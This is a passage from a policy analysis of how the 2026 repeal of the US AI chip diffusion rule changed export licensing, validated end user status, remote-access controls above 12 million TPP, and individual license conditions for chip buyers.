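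BIS also kept the worldwide reach of the "foreign direct product" rule, the basis for US authority over advanced chips made abroad, even though the worldwide license requirement is gone. Before the diffusion rule, that authority depended partly on where the chips were going. BIS extended it to every destination in January 2025, and without that extension it could not easily regulate an Nvidia chip shipped from Taiwan to a data center in Poland. BIS had good reason to keep the extension because the new controls on remote access apply to data centers anywhere.

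### Did the October 2024 authorization go too?

The diffusion rule rewrote section 748.15 to create the Universal and National Validated End User statuses. The November 1, 2024 version of BIS's *§ 748.15 Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)* has only two types of authorization, a general one and one for data centers.

Deleting the 2025 text would not automatically have brought back the 2024 text, because the diffusion rule had replaced it. BIS could have restored the earlier version, or deleted data center authorizations and left only the general program.

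Gayed's account suggests full deletion. The newsletter says BIS removed "the Data Center VEU framework" from the section, which, read literally, includes the October 2024 authorization. But the account is unconfirmed, and Gayed describes the data center program as part of the January 2025 rule without mentioning that it was three months older. If Gayed didn't distinguish between the two versions, the same words could describe the removal of only the newer one.

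The Federal Register summary doesn't make clear whether the repeal restored the 2024 text. BIS listed Part 748 among the parts it was amending, which fits either outcome. It described the repeal as covering changes made by the diffusion rule, which is slightly more consistent with restoring the 2024 text. The safest conclusion is that Universal and National status are gone and that the October 2024 authorization was probably removed too. A company hoping to use that authorization would need to check the amended section itself.

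A similar question arises for Supplements No. 8, 9 and 10 to Part 748, which eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations, still listed in its contents before the repeal. Supplement No. 10 contained only the data center guidelines, so repealing both statuses leaves it with no purpose. Supplements No. 8 and 9 also set the application requirements and committee procedure for the older general program. BIS had no obvious reason to abolish those and would only have needed to remove the passages about data centers.

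### Where exporters still need a license

Whether the 2024 authorization survived matters less now, because buyers in countries with no license requirement gain nothing from validated status.

Under the diffusion rule, the Warsaw company needed National status, with all its conditions, to run 100,000 H100s in Poland. In December 2026 it can buy the same chips without a license, as long as it does not give companies from the embargoed group too much computing power. The same applies to its planned site in Czechia.

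Exporters still need licenses for four kinds of sale:

- sales to the embargoed group, and to companies anywhere that have their headquarters or ultimate parent there;
- sales to the other countries that needed licenses before 2025, in Country Groups D:1 and D:4;
- sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American;
- sales anywhere of chips for data centers that provide a significant amount of computing power to companies from the embargoed group.

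Country Group D:4, the EAR's list of countries of missile technology concern, includes Saudi Arabia, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and the other Gulf monarchies. D:1 includes Vietnam and much of Central Asia. Morrison Foerster describes the repeal as restoring the license requirements for these groups, which the diffusion rule had absorbed into its worldwide requirement. The July 2026 rule that also covered G42 treats the UAE partly separately.

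The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the five after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Other governments have reason to cooperate because BIS threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new license requirements and a lower status under US export controls. Under the diffusion rule, the United States had asked governments for assurances before their companies could receive large numbers of chips, but it now reserves the right to penalize governments afterwards.

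In the five countries, the exclusion covers companies headquartered in the United States or with an ultimate parent there, if the exporter meets the reporting requirements. Under the diffusion rule, the American company with one million H100-equivalents could place at most 70,000 of them in Malaysia, and only after obtaining Universal status. Now it has no numerical limit there and needs no approval. The French company of the same size had the same Malaysian allowance under Universal status but now needs a license for shipments there. BIS has dropped the division between France and Poland that the European Commission objected to, and both countries' companies are now at a disadvantage to American ones in Southeast Asia's largest data center markets.

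A Malaysian cloud operator is worse off than either in its own country. It needs a license for each purchase, and if the data center authorization is gone, it cannot get a standing approval. Such a company would still benefit from National status, under which it could have held nearly 270,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2026 if its government had reached an arrangement with Washington.

Gayed describes the change as one of the largest deregulatory reversals in modern technology policy. That is accurate for American cloud companies, which no longer face location limits, and for buyers in most of Europe compared with the text of the 2025 rule. But buyers in the five countries had needed no license in practice since May 2025, so the November rule tightened controls on them.

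### The 12 million TPP threshold for remote access

The new control on remote access goes further than the customer rules for status holders did. Since a 2009 advisory opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, BIS had held that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that foreign data centers could therefore rent chips to customers in countries that could not buy them. Under the November rule, renting out computing time is still not an export, but BIS now controls the shipment of the chips according to who will use them.

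Under the new section 744.24, an exporter needs a license if it has "knowledge" that the chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the embargoed group. In the EAR, knowledge includes being aware of a high probability, so an exporter can't avoid the rule by not asking. The limit in H100s is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758.

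That is a little over 5% of the chips the Warsaw company's 20-megawatt site could hold. At a third of peak speed, 758 H100s would take almost 13 years to reach 10^26 operations, the diffusion rule's threshold for controlled weights. They could finish a run of 3 × 10^24 operations in about four and a half months. BIS therefore set the limit far below what frontier training requires, and low enough to also cover smaller models and heavy use of existing ones. The agency wrote that it wanted to keep Chinese companies from using such chips to train or run advanced models.

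It exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. The Chinese retailer from the earlier example, which rented H100s in Malaysia to run a shopping assistant, would have had no problem under the old paragraphs 4 and 7. Now a program that ranks products would qualify for the exemption, but an assistant that holds conversations with customers might not.

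A provider also can't avoid the limit by dividing the chips among nearby buildings. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", which share resources and balance workloads as a unit. If a provider rents a Chinese customer 500 H100s in Johor and 400 in Singapore from linked sites, the total is 900 and the control applies. It is less clear whether several unrelated Chinese customers with 300 chips each would count together. BIS's summary refers to supplying "an entity", which suggests a separate count for each customer, but the word "aggregate" and the aim of the rule point toward a combined total, so a cautious operator would add them together.

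The duty continues after delivery. If the Warsaw company buys chips for Polish banks and later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese customer, the company making the change needs a license, even if it had no part in the original export. A reexporter also cannot rely on the usual exemption for foreign-made products with only a small share of American content.

Data centers that already supplied such customers above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". BIS reviews applications case by case. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable. The 2009 and 2014 opinions give data centers a good argument that they had been allowed to rent out the chips.

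### Conditions in individual licenses

Many of the requirements that the two tiers would have imposed on everyone are now set license by license. In November 2025, before the diffusion rule was repealed, the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or the equivalent, to each of G42 and the Saudi company Humain, subject to security and reporting requirements.

By the CSIS conversion used earlier, 35,000 GB300s amount to about 132,000 H100-equivalents. The ceiling for a National holder in that quarter was just under 100,000, so G42 could buy more through an ordinary license than National status would have allowed. The later approval for license-free chips requires G42 to become a US company by April 2027, a condition that does not appear in Supplement No. 10. Becoming a US company would put G42 in the category that receives the best treatment under the November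 rule.

Individual conditions can fit the risk better than one list for every data center in the world. BIS could set stricter conditions about China for G42 than for a Swiss bank. But while the guidelines in Supplement No. 10 were public, US law generally keeps license files confidential, so competitors and the public can't see what a company has promised or whether similar companies received similar terms.

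BIS has also written standard conditions for some sales to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on January 15, 2026, replaced the presumption of denial for chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 with case-by-case review. By BIS's measure, an H200 has the same computing power as an H100, though it has more memory. The text in the Federal Register requires the applicant to show that:

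- sales to China will not delay orders for American customers or use chip factory capacity needed for them;
- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States;
- the buyer will screen its own customers to prevent unauthorized remote access.

Under the 50% condition, if Nvidia shipped one million H200s to American customers, it could ship up to 500,000 to China and Macau, subject to approval. The diffusion rule had limited all licensed buyers in Poland to a combined total of about 49,900 H100-equivalents over three years. Like the limits on Universal holders, the 50% condition ties the number of chips abroad to the number at home, but it limits a seller's exports to an embargoed country rather than a cloud company's data centers in friendly countries.

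### The old duties and their replacements

The table sets the main duties of the two statuses beside the rules in force in December 2026.

| Duty | Universal and National status | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters test | Universal for the allied group; National mainly for the middle group | License for buyers with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the embargoed group, wherever they are; exclusion for US companies in the five countries |
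| Location limits | Universal: 25% outside the allied group, 7% in one middle-group country, and 50% abroad for US holders | None |
| Ceilings | National: 40,000 to 320,000 H100-equivalents per country, rising over time | No general ceiling; 50% volume condition for H200-class sales to China and Macau |
| Ownership | No military ties or foreign influence linked to the embargoed group; duty to report stakes | Checks by sellers and data centers on who owns or controls their customers; Affiliates Rule on hold until January 10, 2027 |
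| Security | FedRAMP High baseline, physical protection, staff vetting and a yearly attestation | No general standard; conditions in individual licenses and warning signs for exporters |
| Reporting | Stock reports and chip accounts from the holder, twice a year each | Monthly reports from sellers on US companies' purchases in the five countries; other reports as licenses require |
| Customer limits | No frontier training for customers outside the allied group; no transfer of chips to barred parties | License above 12 million TPP for customers from the embargoed group, except for commercial recommender systems |
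| Model weights | Limits on where holders could store and fine-tune controlled weights | No 4E091 classification |
| Host government | Arrangement with Washington for National status | No arrangement needed in most countries; possible penalties for tolerating evasion |

The reporting duty has moved from the data center to its suppliers. According to Gayed, the first monthly reporting cycle under the new section 743.10 starts on December 1, 2026. BIS will receive information about deliveries to American companies in Malaysia more often than it would have from holders of Universal status, but a seller doesn't know whether its customer later moved the chips, scrapped them or rented them out. The exclusion's reporting requirement doesn't apply to American companies elsewhere, including in Poland and India.

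The largest gap is in security. The Warsaw company can fill its site with 14,000 H100s with no more security than its current daytime guard and ISO 27001 certificate. The only checks it faces are those its suppliers choose to make under the May 2025 guidance.

Some of these rules may still change, because BIS is taking comments on the November rule until January 19, 2027. It is an interim final rule, so it applies in the meantime. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the 12 million TPP threshold and on how BIS adds up linked data centers.
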